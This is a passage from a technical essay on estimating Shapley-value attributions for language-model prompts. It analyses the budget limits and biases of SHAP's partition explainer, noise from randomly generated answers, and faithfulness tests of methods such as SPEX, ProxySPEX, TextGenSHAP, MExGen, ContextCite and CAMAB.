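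A group can also receive a large credit either because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several important members, as *Dimensions of Power* points out. Telling these apart requires more model calls to test members within the group.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another. They say there is no gold standard and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative. With 500 calls, dividing a prompt into 50 players in two different ways would leave about five orders for each division.

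## What does the partition method return when its calls run out?

The partition method in the SHAP library adjusts how finely it divides the prompt as it runs, unlike manual grouping, where an analyst has to choose the groups before seeing any results. The method starts with the whole prompt, splits it in two, and keeps splitting the groups with the largest effects until it reaches single tokens or runs out of calls. If the calls run out first, it divides the credit of each remaining group equally among its tokens.

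Many users get this method without choosing it, because SHAP uses it by default for text and images, according to the *Partition explainer* page of its documentation. The method is also the default for SHAP explanations in ferret, a toolkit for explaining text classifiers.

### From tokens to a tree

The splits follow a partition tree, which the library builds before it computes any attributions. It starts with single tokens and repeatedly merges two neighbouring groups, so every group is an unbroken stretch of text. It chooses each pair using a score that favours small groups and delays merges across punctuation, which tends to keep clauses and sentences together.

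*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a set of debugging notes in Chinese, traces the merges for the text "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The first pairs are "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". "Taste" joins "have no", and then the words of each clause merge. The exclamation mark and the full stop join next, and then the two clauses merge. The tokenizer's start and end markers join last.

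The explained model does not affect this tree. To make tokens absent, SHAP replaces them with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also collapse a run of absent tokens into a single mask, so the reference for a long prompt may be one ellipsis.

### Two calls for every split

The source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, works as follows:

1. Score the reference and the complete prompt, and put the whole prompt in a queue as one group.
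2. Take the group with the largest weighted effect from the queue and split it into its two children.
3. Score the prompt with only the first child of the group present, then with only the second. The tokens outside the group stay as they were. This takes two calls.
4. Calculate the effect of each child twice, once with its sibling absent and once with its sibling present. Put all four results in the queue, each with half the weight of the parent.
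5. Repeat until only single tokens remain or the budget is spent.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation as a recursive formula. Let $T$ be a group with children $T_1$ and $T_2$, let $Q$ be the set of tokens present outside it, and let token $i$ be in $T_1$. Its credit is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)&\text{if }T\text{ was split}\\[6pt]\dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|}&\text{if it was not}\end{cases}$$

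If the method splits every group, it returns the nested version of the Owen value from the previous section. The approximation comes from the second line of the formula.

The film sentence shows the effect of both lines. The score in the debugging notes is a small classifier's log-odds that the text is positive. It was −0.69 for the reference, 8.45 for "What a great movie!" alone, −3.03 for "if you have no taste." alone, and 8.78 for the complete text. The second clause lowered the score by 2.34 on its own but raised it by 0.33 when the praise was present, an average change of −1.00. The program stopped before splitting that clause, so each of its six tokens received −0.17, including "if" and the full stop. In the other clause, "great" and "movie" each received 3.89.

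Those notes describe versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the library, which used only half of the stated budget. The code in *_partition.py* allows 500 calls by default, including two for the reference and the complete prompt. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no change to this budget up to version 0.52.0, released in May 2026. This would be just enough for the film sentence, whose tree takes 496 calls.

Three quarters of those 496 calls are repeats. The tree treats the start and end markers as players, but the masker never removes them. The program therefore scores every partial text four times, once for each combination of markers counted as present or absent, and only 124 of the prompts are distinct. The debugging notes point out the repetition and suggest storing the scores, but *_partition.py* does not do this.

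Longer texts soon exceed the default budget. For a balanced tree, in which every split halves the group, finishing takes

$$\frac{2(n^2-1)}{3}+2$$

calls for $n$ tokens. That is 172 calls for 16 tokens, 684 for 32 and about 700,000 for 1,024. SHAP advertises this quadratic growth as an advantage, which it is compared with $2^n$, but 500 calls still leave most prompts unfinished.

### One decisive token

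An unfinished tree does little harm to the attributions if the program uses its calls on the right branches. The easiest test is a prompt whose score is 1 when one particular token is present and 0 when it is absent, whatever else the prompt contains. That token's Shapley value and Owen value are both 1, and a single random ordering of the tokens would be enough to find this.

The first split shows which half contains the token. But that half has an effect of 1 with the other half absent and again with it present, so it enters the queue twice. Each of those entries produces two more at the next level, and the program has to follow the same token down 2, 4, 8 and more branches. Isolating it completely takes

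$$2+4+8+\dots+n=2(n-1)$$

calls, plus two for the reference and the complete prompt. The total is 16 for 8 tokens and 2,048 for 1,024.

With a smaller budget, the token's credit is easy to calculate. Before any split it receives $1/n$, like every other token. Each useful split replaces one entry with two entries of half the weight, on a group of half the size, and this adds another $1/n$. After $B$ calls the decisive token therefore has a credit of

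$$\frac{B}{2n}$$

until it reaches 1. The table gives the results for the default of 500 calls.

| Tokens in the prompt | Calls to isolate the token | Its credit after 500 calls | Irrelevant tokens with the same credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.06 | 15 |

At 1,024 tokens, the decisive token and its three neighbours each receive 0.244, and the next four tokens receive 0.006 each. The credits add up to 1, as they should. If the software broke ties at random, it would identify the decisive token as the most important in a quarter of cases.

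These figures are slightly optimistic because the program takes several groups from the queue at once and scores them as a batch. Early on, few groups in the queue have any effect, so the program fills the batch with groups that have none and wastes calls on them.

### Two effects that cancel

The queue can also direct calls away from tokens that matter. Suppose the second half of the 1,024-token prompt also contains two neighbouring tokens, one that raises the score by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, while the decisive token stays in the first half. Any group in the second half that contains both new tokens has an effect of zero, so it goes to the back of the queue with the irrelevant text. The program uses all 500 calls on the decisive token and reports exactly zero for the other two, whose true values are 1 and −1.

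Quadrupling the budget would not help much. The program needs 2,048 calls for the decisive token before it turns to the groups with no apparent effect. It can only choose among those groups at random, so finding the pair could take many thousands more calls.

Partial cancellation is fairly common in practice, though exact cancellation is rare. The "A" and "B." of the flight prompt's instruction have credits of 0.44 and −1.30. If the method left them together in an unfinished group, each would receive the average, −0.43, and the "A" would appear to push the answer the wrong way.

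### Why reruns agree on a biased result

Rerunning the method would not reveal any of these errors. Unlike permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, the partition method uses random numbers only to break ties between groups with equal priority. Exact ties are unusual with real model scores. They are common in the example of the decisive token, where the program randomly picks 122 of 128 equally weighted entries to split, but every choice leads to the same credits.

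The ranking stability is then perfect and the standard error is zero, but the decisive token's credit is 0.76 too low. This error is bias, so averaging reruns with the same tree and budget doesn't reduce it.

Moving the group boundaries does reveal the problem. Suppose the decisive token is number 513 and shares its credit with tokens 514 to 516. If the boundaries shift by two places, its group becomes tokens 511 to 514. Tokens 515 and 516 then lose nearly all their credit, and 511 and 512 gain the same amount, although the model and the prompt are the same. Only token 513 keeps its credit of 0.24 in all four possible boundary positions. Trying all four positions takes 2,000 calls, almost as many as isolating the token in one tree. Deleting the group's four tokens one at a time from the complete prompt would find it in four calls.

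Rashid and colleagues measured how much the choice of tree affects attributions for images, where SHAP by default divides the picture into ever smaller rectangles. They kept the Owen formula and the number of calls but used a tree that follows the picture's colours and outlines. With budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 calls, the new tree located the relevant objects better in almost every experiment. Twenty people also ranked four kinds of explanation for usefulness, placing the new tree first in 51% of rankings and the rectangular one first in 6%. This image-based tree can't be used for text, but attributions for any prompt too long to finish within the call limit should also depend on the tree.

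### The cheaper setting

The `fixed_context` option reduces the number of calls by scoring each child only with its sibling present (a value of 1) or only with it absent (0), instead of both ways as the default does. With either setting, each group enters the queue only once, so any tree of $n$ tokens takes at most $2n$ calls, and the default budget is enough for trees of up to 250 tokens. In the 1,024-token prompt, 22 calls are enough to give the decisive token its full credit of 1.

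The program needs fewer calls because it measures each token's left-out effect instead. It keeps every sibling present, so by the time it reaches a single token, the rest of the prompt is present too. Left-out effects do not generally add up to the total, so the program records the difference at each split as an interaction and assigns it to the group. It then divides these amounts among the group's tokens in proportion to size, as it does with unfinished groups.

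Suppose two tokens in opposite halves of the prompt state the same fact, and either is enough for a score of 1. Both have left-out effects of zero, so the credit of 1 stays with the whole prompt and each of the 1,024 tokens receives 0.001. The two tokens that state the fact therefore receive the same credit as the filler, although their Owen values are 1/2 each. If both tokens are necessary instead, they receive 0.999 each and every other token receives −0.001. More calls cannot correct either result, because the tree is already finished.

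SHAP's text plot shows the first case better than the list of token credits does. It displays a group as a single chunk when the group's separate effects are below 1% of its interaction, and here that chunk would be the whole prompt. A program that reads only the token credits doesn't get this grouping.

One of SHAP's own examples, on film reviews, sets `fixed_context` to 1, and researchers have used the same setting. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) looked for words that make school test questions easier for one group of students than for another of equal ability. They trained language models to predict this difference from the text of about 42,000 questions and used the partition method to assign credit to each token. The questions averaged 124 tokens, with a maximum of 512. Maeda and Lu report other settings but not the call budget. If they used the default,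 the method would have finished a question of average length, but one of 512 tokens would have needed up to 1,024 calls.

One test of the credits replaced the most influential token in each question with a marker for an unknown word. For tokens that favoured female students, the correlation between the credit and the change in the prediction was 0.95 in one type of model and 0.90 in the other. For tokens that favoured male students, the absolute value of the correlation was 0.71 in the first type and 0.28 in the second.

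The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because with this setting a token's credit already includes the effect of masking that token alone, so the test largely repeats the measurement. The correlation of 0.28 is more informative. It suggests that much of those credits came from something other than single-token effects, possibly shared interactions. Such interactions might also help explain why words such as "a", "for" and "is" were among the most influential, a result Maeda and Lu attribute to the model's attention to irrelevant information.

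### Is it reasonable to credit a chunk?

According to the SHAP library's documentation, leaving credit on groups is undesirable for tables, where two columns in a group may have little to do with each other, but works well for text because "allocating credit to a contiguous chunk of the input makes sense".

This is a good argument for reporting credit for the chunk as a whole. In the decisive-token example, the four-token chunk has a total credit of 0.98, which is almost right, and telling readers that these four tokens together drove the score would not mislead them. But the method returns a separate number for each token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the result as giving every token in a span the same score. An unusual run of equal credits is then the only hint that the method never tested those tokens separately.

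The argument also assumes that the chunk is a sensible unit. Punctuation is a reasonable guide to clauses, but it cannot show the model's own dependencies. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification* (2022) objects to any rule that merges only neighbouring groups, since transformers can relate words that are far apart. A name in the first paragraph and a pronoun in the last may jointly affect the output, but any contiguous chunk that contains both must also contain everything in between. Even a sensible chunk doesn't help with the tokens that cancel. Its total of zero is correct, but readers can't tell from it whether the words inside matter.

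Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the partition method with alternatives that score whole sentences first, then divide only the most important ones into phrases or words. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the score fell. The partition method did worse in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, even though it had at least as many calls. For Llama 3 8B answering questions about short passages, its result was 38.5, compared with 57.0 for a local version of Shapley values and 54.9 for left-out effects. The methods differed in more than how they divide leftover credit, so we can't attribute the gap to that alone. But the gap does suggest that when calls are limited, it is better to start from sentences and refine a few of them than to follow SHAP's default tree.

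## What if the model's answers are themselves random?

The standard errors of permutation sampling and regression assume that scoring a coalition twice gives the same number. This assumption can fail when the score comes from text the model generates for each call. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer the same partial prompt differently each time. If a second model grades the answer, the grade can vary too.

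In their document-valuation study, Ye and Yoganarasimhan had GPT-4o summarise subsets of product reviews and grade each summary from 0 to 10. They also had it summarise the same reviews ten times and compared the embeddings of the summaries. The average cosine similarity was 0.73 at a temperature of 1, where the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, where it should always pick the most likely token, the similarity was 0.98, so the summaries still differed slightly.

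### Reading probabilities removes most of the noise

Scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability avoids sampling, so the same text should produce the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors. These errors can vary between calls because computers round after each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the order often depends on how many other users' prompts the server is processing in the same batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed only affects how the model picks tokens.

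In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated the same questions 50 times on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Most of those probabilities were close to zero, where rounding has little effect. The variation was largest for probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, where close choices like the flight question fall. A change from 0.50 to 0.55 is 0.2 log-odds, about as much as the price "$200" contributed to Muse Glimmer's answer.

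This noise is sometimes avoidable. Mohammadi configured three of the four models in the flight study so that a prompt's score did not depend on the other prompts in its batch, and repeated readings then agreed to within a millionth of a log-odds unit. Qwen 3.8 27B did not support that configuration, and its scores varied by up to 0.25 log-odds depending on the batch.

Many closed models do not provide all the necessary probabilities, and access can differ even between closely related models. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini.

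When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer varies between calls, even if that probability is available, because it depends on reasoning that the model samples anew each time. Mohammadi turned reasoning off, or set it to its lowest level, so that the first token was the answer.

### New orders or repeated answers?

When scores are random, an analyst can use extra calls to sample new orders or to score each coalition several times and average the results. Let $r$ be the number of draws per coalition, where a draw is one newly generated and scored answer. Let $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ be the standard deviation of one coalition's scores, and $\sigma_{\text{order}}$ the standard deviation of a player's contributions across orders if every coalition had its average score.

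A contribution is the difference between two scores. Each score is an average of $r$ draws and has a variance of $\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2/r$, so the random answers add twice that amount to the variance of the contribution. Averaging over $T$ independent orders divides the total by $T$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{order}}^2+2\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2/r}{T}$$

With $n$ players, each order takes about $nr$ calls, so a budget of $C$ calls pays for $T=C/(nr)$ orders. Substituting this gives

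$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{n}{C}\left(r\,\sigma_{\text{order}}^2+2\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2\right)$$

Repeating draws increases the first term and does not reduce the second, because the same number of answers enters the average either way. One draw per coalition is therefore best, however noisy the answers are. The table shows the standard error for the flight prompt with 4,900 calls if both standard deviations are 0.3.

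| Draws per coalition | Orders | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.303 |

Sensitivity analysis, which measures how uncertain inputs affect a model's output, also uses Shapley values. There too, each step of an order needs its own random sample. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that the estimates converge as the number of orders grows, even if the sample at each step stays the same size.

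Random answers can still cause large errors at small budgets. Suppose a closed model answers the flight question with a single letter, and the score is 1 for "A" and 0 for "B". When both answers are equally likely, $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ is 0.5. With 300 calls, or six orders, the random replies alone could then give each word a standard error of 0.29, even though the whole prompt can change the score by at most 1.

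A single reply also can't be used to estimate log-odds, because it gives an estimated probability of 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Even 100 replies to the complete flight prompt would leave a standard error of about 0.20 in its estimated log-odds. Dividing the probability of "A" instead is easier, but it puts the credits on a different scale.

Repeats make sense when they cost less than new prompts. For example, grading an existing summary again is cheaper than writing and grading a new one. If writing an answer costs as much as $k$ gradings, the best number of gradings per answer is

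$$g=\sqrt{\frac{2k\,\sigma_{\text{grade}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{order}}^2+2\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{grade}}$ are the standard deviations due to writing and grading. With three equal standard deviations and $k=10$, this gives two or three gradings.

Repeats are also necessary when a prompt has so few players that the analyst scores every coalition. Scoring them all eliminates the error from sampling orders, and only further draws can reduce the remaining noise.

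### A cached run adds up but is still random

Random scores can also break the rule that the credits add up to the total, as Naudot and colleagues prove in *llmSHAP*. Two players are enough to see why. Their Shapley values are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[v(a)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(ab)-v(b)\big]$$

$$\phi_b=\tfrac12\big[v(b)-v(\emptyset)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(ab)-v(a)\big]$$

The score for *a* alone counts positively toward *a*'s credit and negatively toward *b*'s, so it should cancel when the credits are added. But if the program calls the model again each time it needs a score, it may get 0.8 when computing *a*'s credit and 0.6 when computing *b*'s. The sum of the credits is then 0.1 too high.

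Naudot and colleagues restore the rule by caching each coalition's score the first time they compute it and reusing it after that. Every coalition then has one fixed score, so the Shapley axioms hold for those scores. Caching also reduces the exact calculation for ten players from 10,240 calls to 1,024.

Caching does not make any player's credit more accurate, however. Each coalition appears only once in a given player's formula, so the standard error of that player's credit is the same with or without the cache. An analyst could use the saved calls to draw ten answers per coalition and cache their average, which would cut the variance to a tenth. Caching the average also restores the correct total. Naudot and colleagues warn that repeated sampling does not restore it, which is true if the program computes a new average at every use.

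Two cached runs can give different credits even though both satisfy every axiom. Suppose that in the three-player game, the model answers correctly 90% of the time when given the question and one of the two statements, and always when given all three sentences. If only the cached answer for a and c is wrong, the credits are 0 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/2 for c. If only the one for b and c is wrong, a gets 1/2, b gets 0 and c gets 1/2. Together, these two results occur in 18% of runs. Most other runs give 1/6 to a, 1/6 to b and 2/3 to c, and the credits add up to 1 in every run.

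Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, study the same problem in data markets, where a hospital might supply a new random sample of patient records for each valuation. The exact Shapley values change with each set of samples, so Jia and Pei estimate their average and variance over several independent sets. They point out that if each valuation uses only a few orders, the observed variance also includes the error from sampling those orders. For a prompt, the equivalent is to empty the cache and repeat the whole calculation several times.

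Naudot and colleagues tested caching at a temperature of 0.2, on the same symptom prompts they used to test sliding windows. They scored each answer by its similarity to the original diagnosis, then used cosine similarity to compare the credits from cached and uncached runs. This agreement varied less with the number of symptoms for caching than for left-out effects or sliding windows.

This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the uncached run used for comparison was just as noisy for each symptom. Cosine similarity can also be high when the two runs rank different symptoms first. Credits of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, have a similarity of 0.97 with credits of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Naudot and colleagues caution that caching can make a model look less random than it is.

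### How many summaries, and how many gradings?

Ye and Yoganarasimhan score all 255 subsets of eight reviews, so they had to decide how many times to summarize each subset and grade each summary. To find out where the noise came from, they ran a smaller test with three summaries of each subset and three gradings of each summary. They attributed 53% of the variance to writing the summaries and 47% to grading them. However, the average of three gradings still contains a third of the grading variance, which they counted as summary noise. Correcting for this changes the split to about 44% from writing and 56% from grading.

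Ye and Yoganarasimhan then tried every combination of one to four summaries and one to four gradings on a single query with four reviews, and repeated each combination six times. With one summary, the average variance of the Shapley values was 0.158 for one grading, 0.151 for two, 0.079 for three and 0.062 for four. With two gradings, adding a second summary reduced the variance from 0.151 to 0.032. They conclude that going beyond two summaries or three gradings helps little.

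Averaging more summaries should bring diminishing returns, but six repeats are too few to tell where the gains become negligible. Adding a second summary should at most halve the variance, but here it cut the variance by almost 80%. The difference could be estimation error, since a variance estimated from six values is typically off by about 60%.

The main study used one summary and four gradings because summaries are longer and cost more to generate. If 44% of the variance comes from the summaries, this leaves 58% of the variance of a single summary graded once. Two summaries graded once each would leave 50% and take four calls instead of five, though they might not cost less. The study also used a temperature of 0.1 for summaries, partly to get more varied wording, which doesn't help in calculating credits.

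A further test compared one grading with four on five queries with five reviews each. The variance of the Shapley values fell from about 0.25 with one grading to 0.05 with four. Four gradings can at best cut the variance to a quarter, and only if the summaries add no noise, so the test probably reused the same summaries and measured only the grading noise. If so, it cannot show that one summary is enough.

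Repeating the grading only for the subsets that most affect the credits would take fewer calls. The Shapley formula gives far more weight to subsets with one, seven or eight reviews than to those in between. If grading noise is the same for every subset, these 17 subsets account for 85% of the variance it adds to the credits. Grading their summaries four times each, and the rest once, would take 51 extra calls and cut that variance by 64%. Grading all 255 summaries four times would take 765 extra calls and cut it by 75%.

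How much the remaining noise matters depends on how the values are used. For a question about a game controller, the eight reviews had values between 0.17 and 1.83, with the second and third highest at 1.61 and 1.58. A variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22, and although values based on eight reviews should be steadier than that, a gap of 0.03 is still too small to show which of the two reviews was more useful. A platform that pays in proportion to the values would pay both authors nearly the same anyway.

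## How do these attributions perform on long prompts?

Researchers cannot compare the credits for a long prompt with exact Shapley values, so they rely on four other tests, which can give conflicting results for the same attribution.

The first test compares estimates with exact values on a prompt with only a few players, in the hope that the estimator behaves similarly on longer ones. The second checks whether the highest-ranked pieces are the ones people marked as necessary for answering a question. People mark what a reader would need, but the model may have used something else.

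A removal test deletes the highest-ranked pieces and measures how much the score changes. The result can depend on how many pieces the test deletes. Suppose sentences a and b state the same fact, and the score is 0.8 if either is present, plus 0.3 if sentence c is present. The Shapley values of a, b and c are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so the top-ranked sentence is a or b, and deleting it changes nothing because the other remains. Ranking sentences by how much the score drops when each is left out alone puts c first, and deleting c lowers the score by 0.3. If the test deletes two sentences, the Shapley ranking does better because it removes both a and b, which lowers the score by 0.8, while the other ranking still lowers it by only 0.3.

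The fourth test measures faithfulness, or how well the credits predict the score when pieces are missing. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, draw 10,000 random coalitions per text, with each piece present half the time, and calculate

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}$$

where $\hat v(S)$ is the predicted score and $\bar v$ the average score. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. Worse predictions than that give a negative number.

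### Exact Shapley values can fail the faithfulness test

Banzhaf values give the best predictions on these random coalitions among methods that add up credits. In the three-player game, Banzhaf values with a suitable constant reach an $R^2$ of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the exact Shapley values.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose ten paragraphs state the same fact and the model needs any one of them, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10. A random coalition contains about five paragraphs, so its predicted score is about 0.5, but the true score is 1 for every coalition except the empty one. The exact Shapley values have an $R^2$ of about −280. Adding a constant to the predictions raises it to about −25, still far below the 0.01 that Banzhaf values achieve.

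Something similar probably happens on long prompts. With 1,000 words, 95% of the random coalitions contain between 469 and 531 of them. Shapley credits add up to the difference between the scores of the complete prompt and the reference, so they predict a score roughly halfway between the two for nearly all of these coalitions. If the model scores almost as badly with half the words as it does on the reference, these predictions are all too high.

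Sampling error also lowers $R^2$, because small errors accumulate over many words. If each of 1,500 credits is off by 0.05 and the errors sum to zero, the predicted scores are typically off by almost 1. A low $R^2$ alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimate is inaccurate or the exact Shapley values would also have predicted the scores poorly.

### SPEX: tens of thousands of calls

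SPEX estimates interactions as well as the effects of single pieces. It writes the score as a sum over sets of pieces, in which each set $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$. The coefficient counts positively if an even number of the set's pieces are present and negatively if an odd number are. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large, and find them as follows:

1. Form eight random groups, each with about half the pieces, and go through all 256 ways of selecting groups. A piece is present if it belongs to an odd number of selected groups. The 256 scores yield 256 sums of coefficients, many of which contain only one large coefficient.
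2. Repeat this with certain pieces flipped from present to absent or the reverse. A flip changes the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped pieces, so the pattern of signs over many flips identifies the set. An error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication, determines the flips, so that a few wrong signs do no harm.
3. Subtract each coefficient found from the sums that contain it, and look for others that now stand alone.

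SPEX uses three sets of groups. For 1,000 pieces, it needs 56 versions of each, including the unflipped one, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls.

Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews with the small classifier DistilBERT, and on two question-answering collections, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama 3.2 3B. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA's require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the average $R^2$, and its fifth column shows the better of two additive methods, Banzhaf values and LIME. LIME fits a sparse linear surrogate with more weight on nearly complete prompts.

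| Texts | Players | Calls | SPEX | Best additive method | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

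On the long texts, SPEX improves on the best additive method by 15% to 20%. KernelSHAP's low scores on the short texts must come mostly from the test, because fifteen pieces form only 32,768 coalitions and more than 16,000 calls should have produced nearly exact Shapley values. On the long texts, its low scores could come from either the test or inaccurate Shapley estimates.

The coefficients also give Shapley values without further calls:

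$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

The Banzhaf value is only the first term, $-2F(\{i\})$. For the question in the three-player game, that term is 3/4 and the joint term for all three players subtracts 1/12, so the Shapley value is 2/3. On a long prompt, the results would be the surrogate's Shapley values, including any bias the surrogate has. Kang and colleagues did not test how close these are to the exact values.

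SPEX also did better than additive methods in removal tests on long inputs. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was exactly the three sentences people had marked as evidence.

### ProxySPEX: about a tenth of the calls

In *ProxySPEX*, the same research group (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the number of model calls. They noticed that when several pieces have a strong joint effect, smaller sets of those pieces usually do too. More than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one piece from one of the strongest interactions were themselves among the strongest. They measured this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, with models that do not generate text.

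Decision trees are good at finding such nested effects. ProxySPEX scores random coalitions, fits boosted trees to the scores and converts the trees into the same kind of coefficients that SPEX uses. About 200 of these coefficients predicted the scores as accurately as the full set did. On the film reviews and images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness using about a tenth as many model calls.

For longer texts, Butler and colleagues budgeted two to eight times $n\log_2 n$ calls. That is 768 to 7,168 calls for HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and 4,096 to 36,864 for film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words. Llama models with eight billion parameters answered the questions. Averaged over the datasets, including the captioned images, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso on single pieces. At the largest budget, removing ProxySPEX's top pieces changed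 the score over 20% more than removing the lasso's.

SPEX also looks less useful at moderate budgets in these experiments, because it was competitive with the lasso on faithfulness only when many model calls were available. Even at the largest budget, it beat the lasso in the removal test only on film reviews.

Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because Kang and colleagues had found that its $R^2$ was below zero. That is reasonable for choosing a good predictor, but it means that ProxySPEX's advantage over the lasso does not show how accurately either method, or KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values.

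### Searching documents first, then words

Another way to save calls is to examine large pieces first and divide only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first samples random orders of whole documents. It then restores words one at a time inside documents whose importance exceeds a threshold, and restores the other documents whole. With ten documents, 100 orders and the model T5-XXL, this reduced the time for one explanation from 20.3 hours to between two and five hours, depending on the thresholds. Checking the model's likely answers in advance, instead of generating each one word by word, reduced the time for the fastest setting to 1.1 hours.

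TextGenSHAP generates a new answer for each coalition. It credits a piece when adding it makes an answer more likely, but subtracts nothing when adding it makes the answer less likely. The credits therefore equal the Shapley values of the answer's probability only if adding a piece never lowers that probability. Otherwise, their sum is too large.

Enouen and colleagues used the document credits to reorder search results, then scored how early the relevant documents appeared, on a scale up to 100. Theirs is one of the few tests that vary the number of orders. Natural Questions and MIRACL are collections of questions to answer from Wikipedia.

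| Ranking | Natural Questions | MIRACL, human labels | MIRACL, model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search results | 84.2 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| TextGenSHAP, 3 orders | 86.0 | 69.6 | 84.7 |
| TextGenSHAP, 10 orders | 87.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 |
| TextGenSHAP, 30 orders | 88.3 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| TextGenSHAP, 100 orders | 88.5 | 77.3 | 86.4 |

On Natural Questions, sampling ten orders gave about three quarters of the improvement from sampling 100, but the model's attention weights, which require no sampling, reached 88.4. With MIRACL's human labels, reordering made the results worse at every budget. Enouen and colleagues blame the labels, because people judged only ten passages per question, and they show examples of relevant passages marked as irrelevant. Their replacement labels count a passage as relevant if it contains an answer that T5-XXL gave from a passage people had marked as relevant.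 These labels fill a gap in the human labels, but they may also favour attributions computed from a closely related model.

MExGen, the sentence-first method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, divides a piece only if its score is both among the top few and above a threshold. It can assign credit using the effect of leaving out each piece, a local Shapley value, or a regression called C-LIME. The local Shapley value removes only a few neighbouring pieces at a time, much like a sliding window. C-LIME uses coalitions with only a few pieces missing, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that five or ten calls per piece can be enough for it.

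In the removal test that compared MExGen with SHAP's partition method, left-out effects scored at most 2.5 points below the best MExGen variant in all eight combinations of model and dataset, where scores ranged from about 13 to 63. This is unsurprising because the test removes at most 20% of the text, which favors methods that use nearly complete prompts. The result gives little reason to estimate Shapley values if the aim is to find text whose removal changes the answer.

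Asking the model itself to rank the pieces takes even fewer model calls than computing left-out effects. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 13.5, the same as left-out effects and slightly below C-LIME's 14.1. On BBC articles from XSUM, they scored 10.5, compared with 12.7 for C-LIME. The smaller Granite 3.3 8B's rankings did much worse, with at most about half MExGen's score when MExGen could use log-probabilities.

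### Twenty to sixty calls for a set of sentences

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) is designed to attribute an answer to sentences in its context. It removes random sets of sentences, scores the original answer each time and fits a lasso to the scores, assuming that only a few sentences matter. If each sentence is present half the time, the fit approximates Banzhaf values, apart from the lasso's shrinkage.

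*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMAB, a method that adaptively chooses which sentences to include in each call. It treats attribution as a bandit problem, in which a player learns the payoffs of several options while choosing among them. CAMAB estimates each sentence's effect and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Before each call, it draws a plausible effect for every sentence and includes the sentences whose draws are positive. It then updates its estimates from the resulting score.

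The experiments used budgets of 20, 40 and 60 model calls on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. Each number is the similarity between the model's original answer and its answer after the top-ranked sentence is removed, so lower is better. Removing a random sentence gave 0.80.

| Calls | CAMAB | ContextCite | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.605 | 0.668 |
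| 40 | 0.509 | 0.601 | 0.562 |
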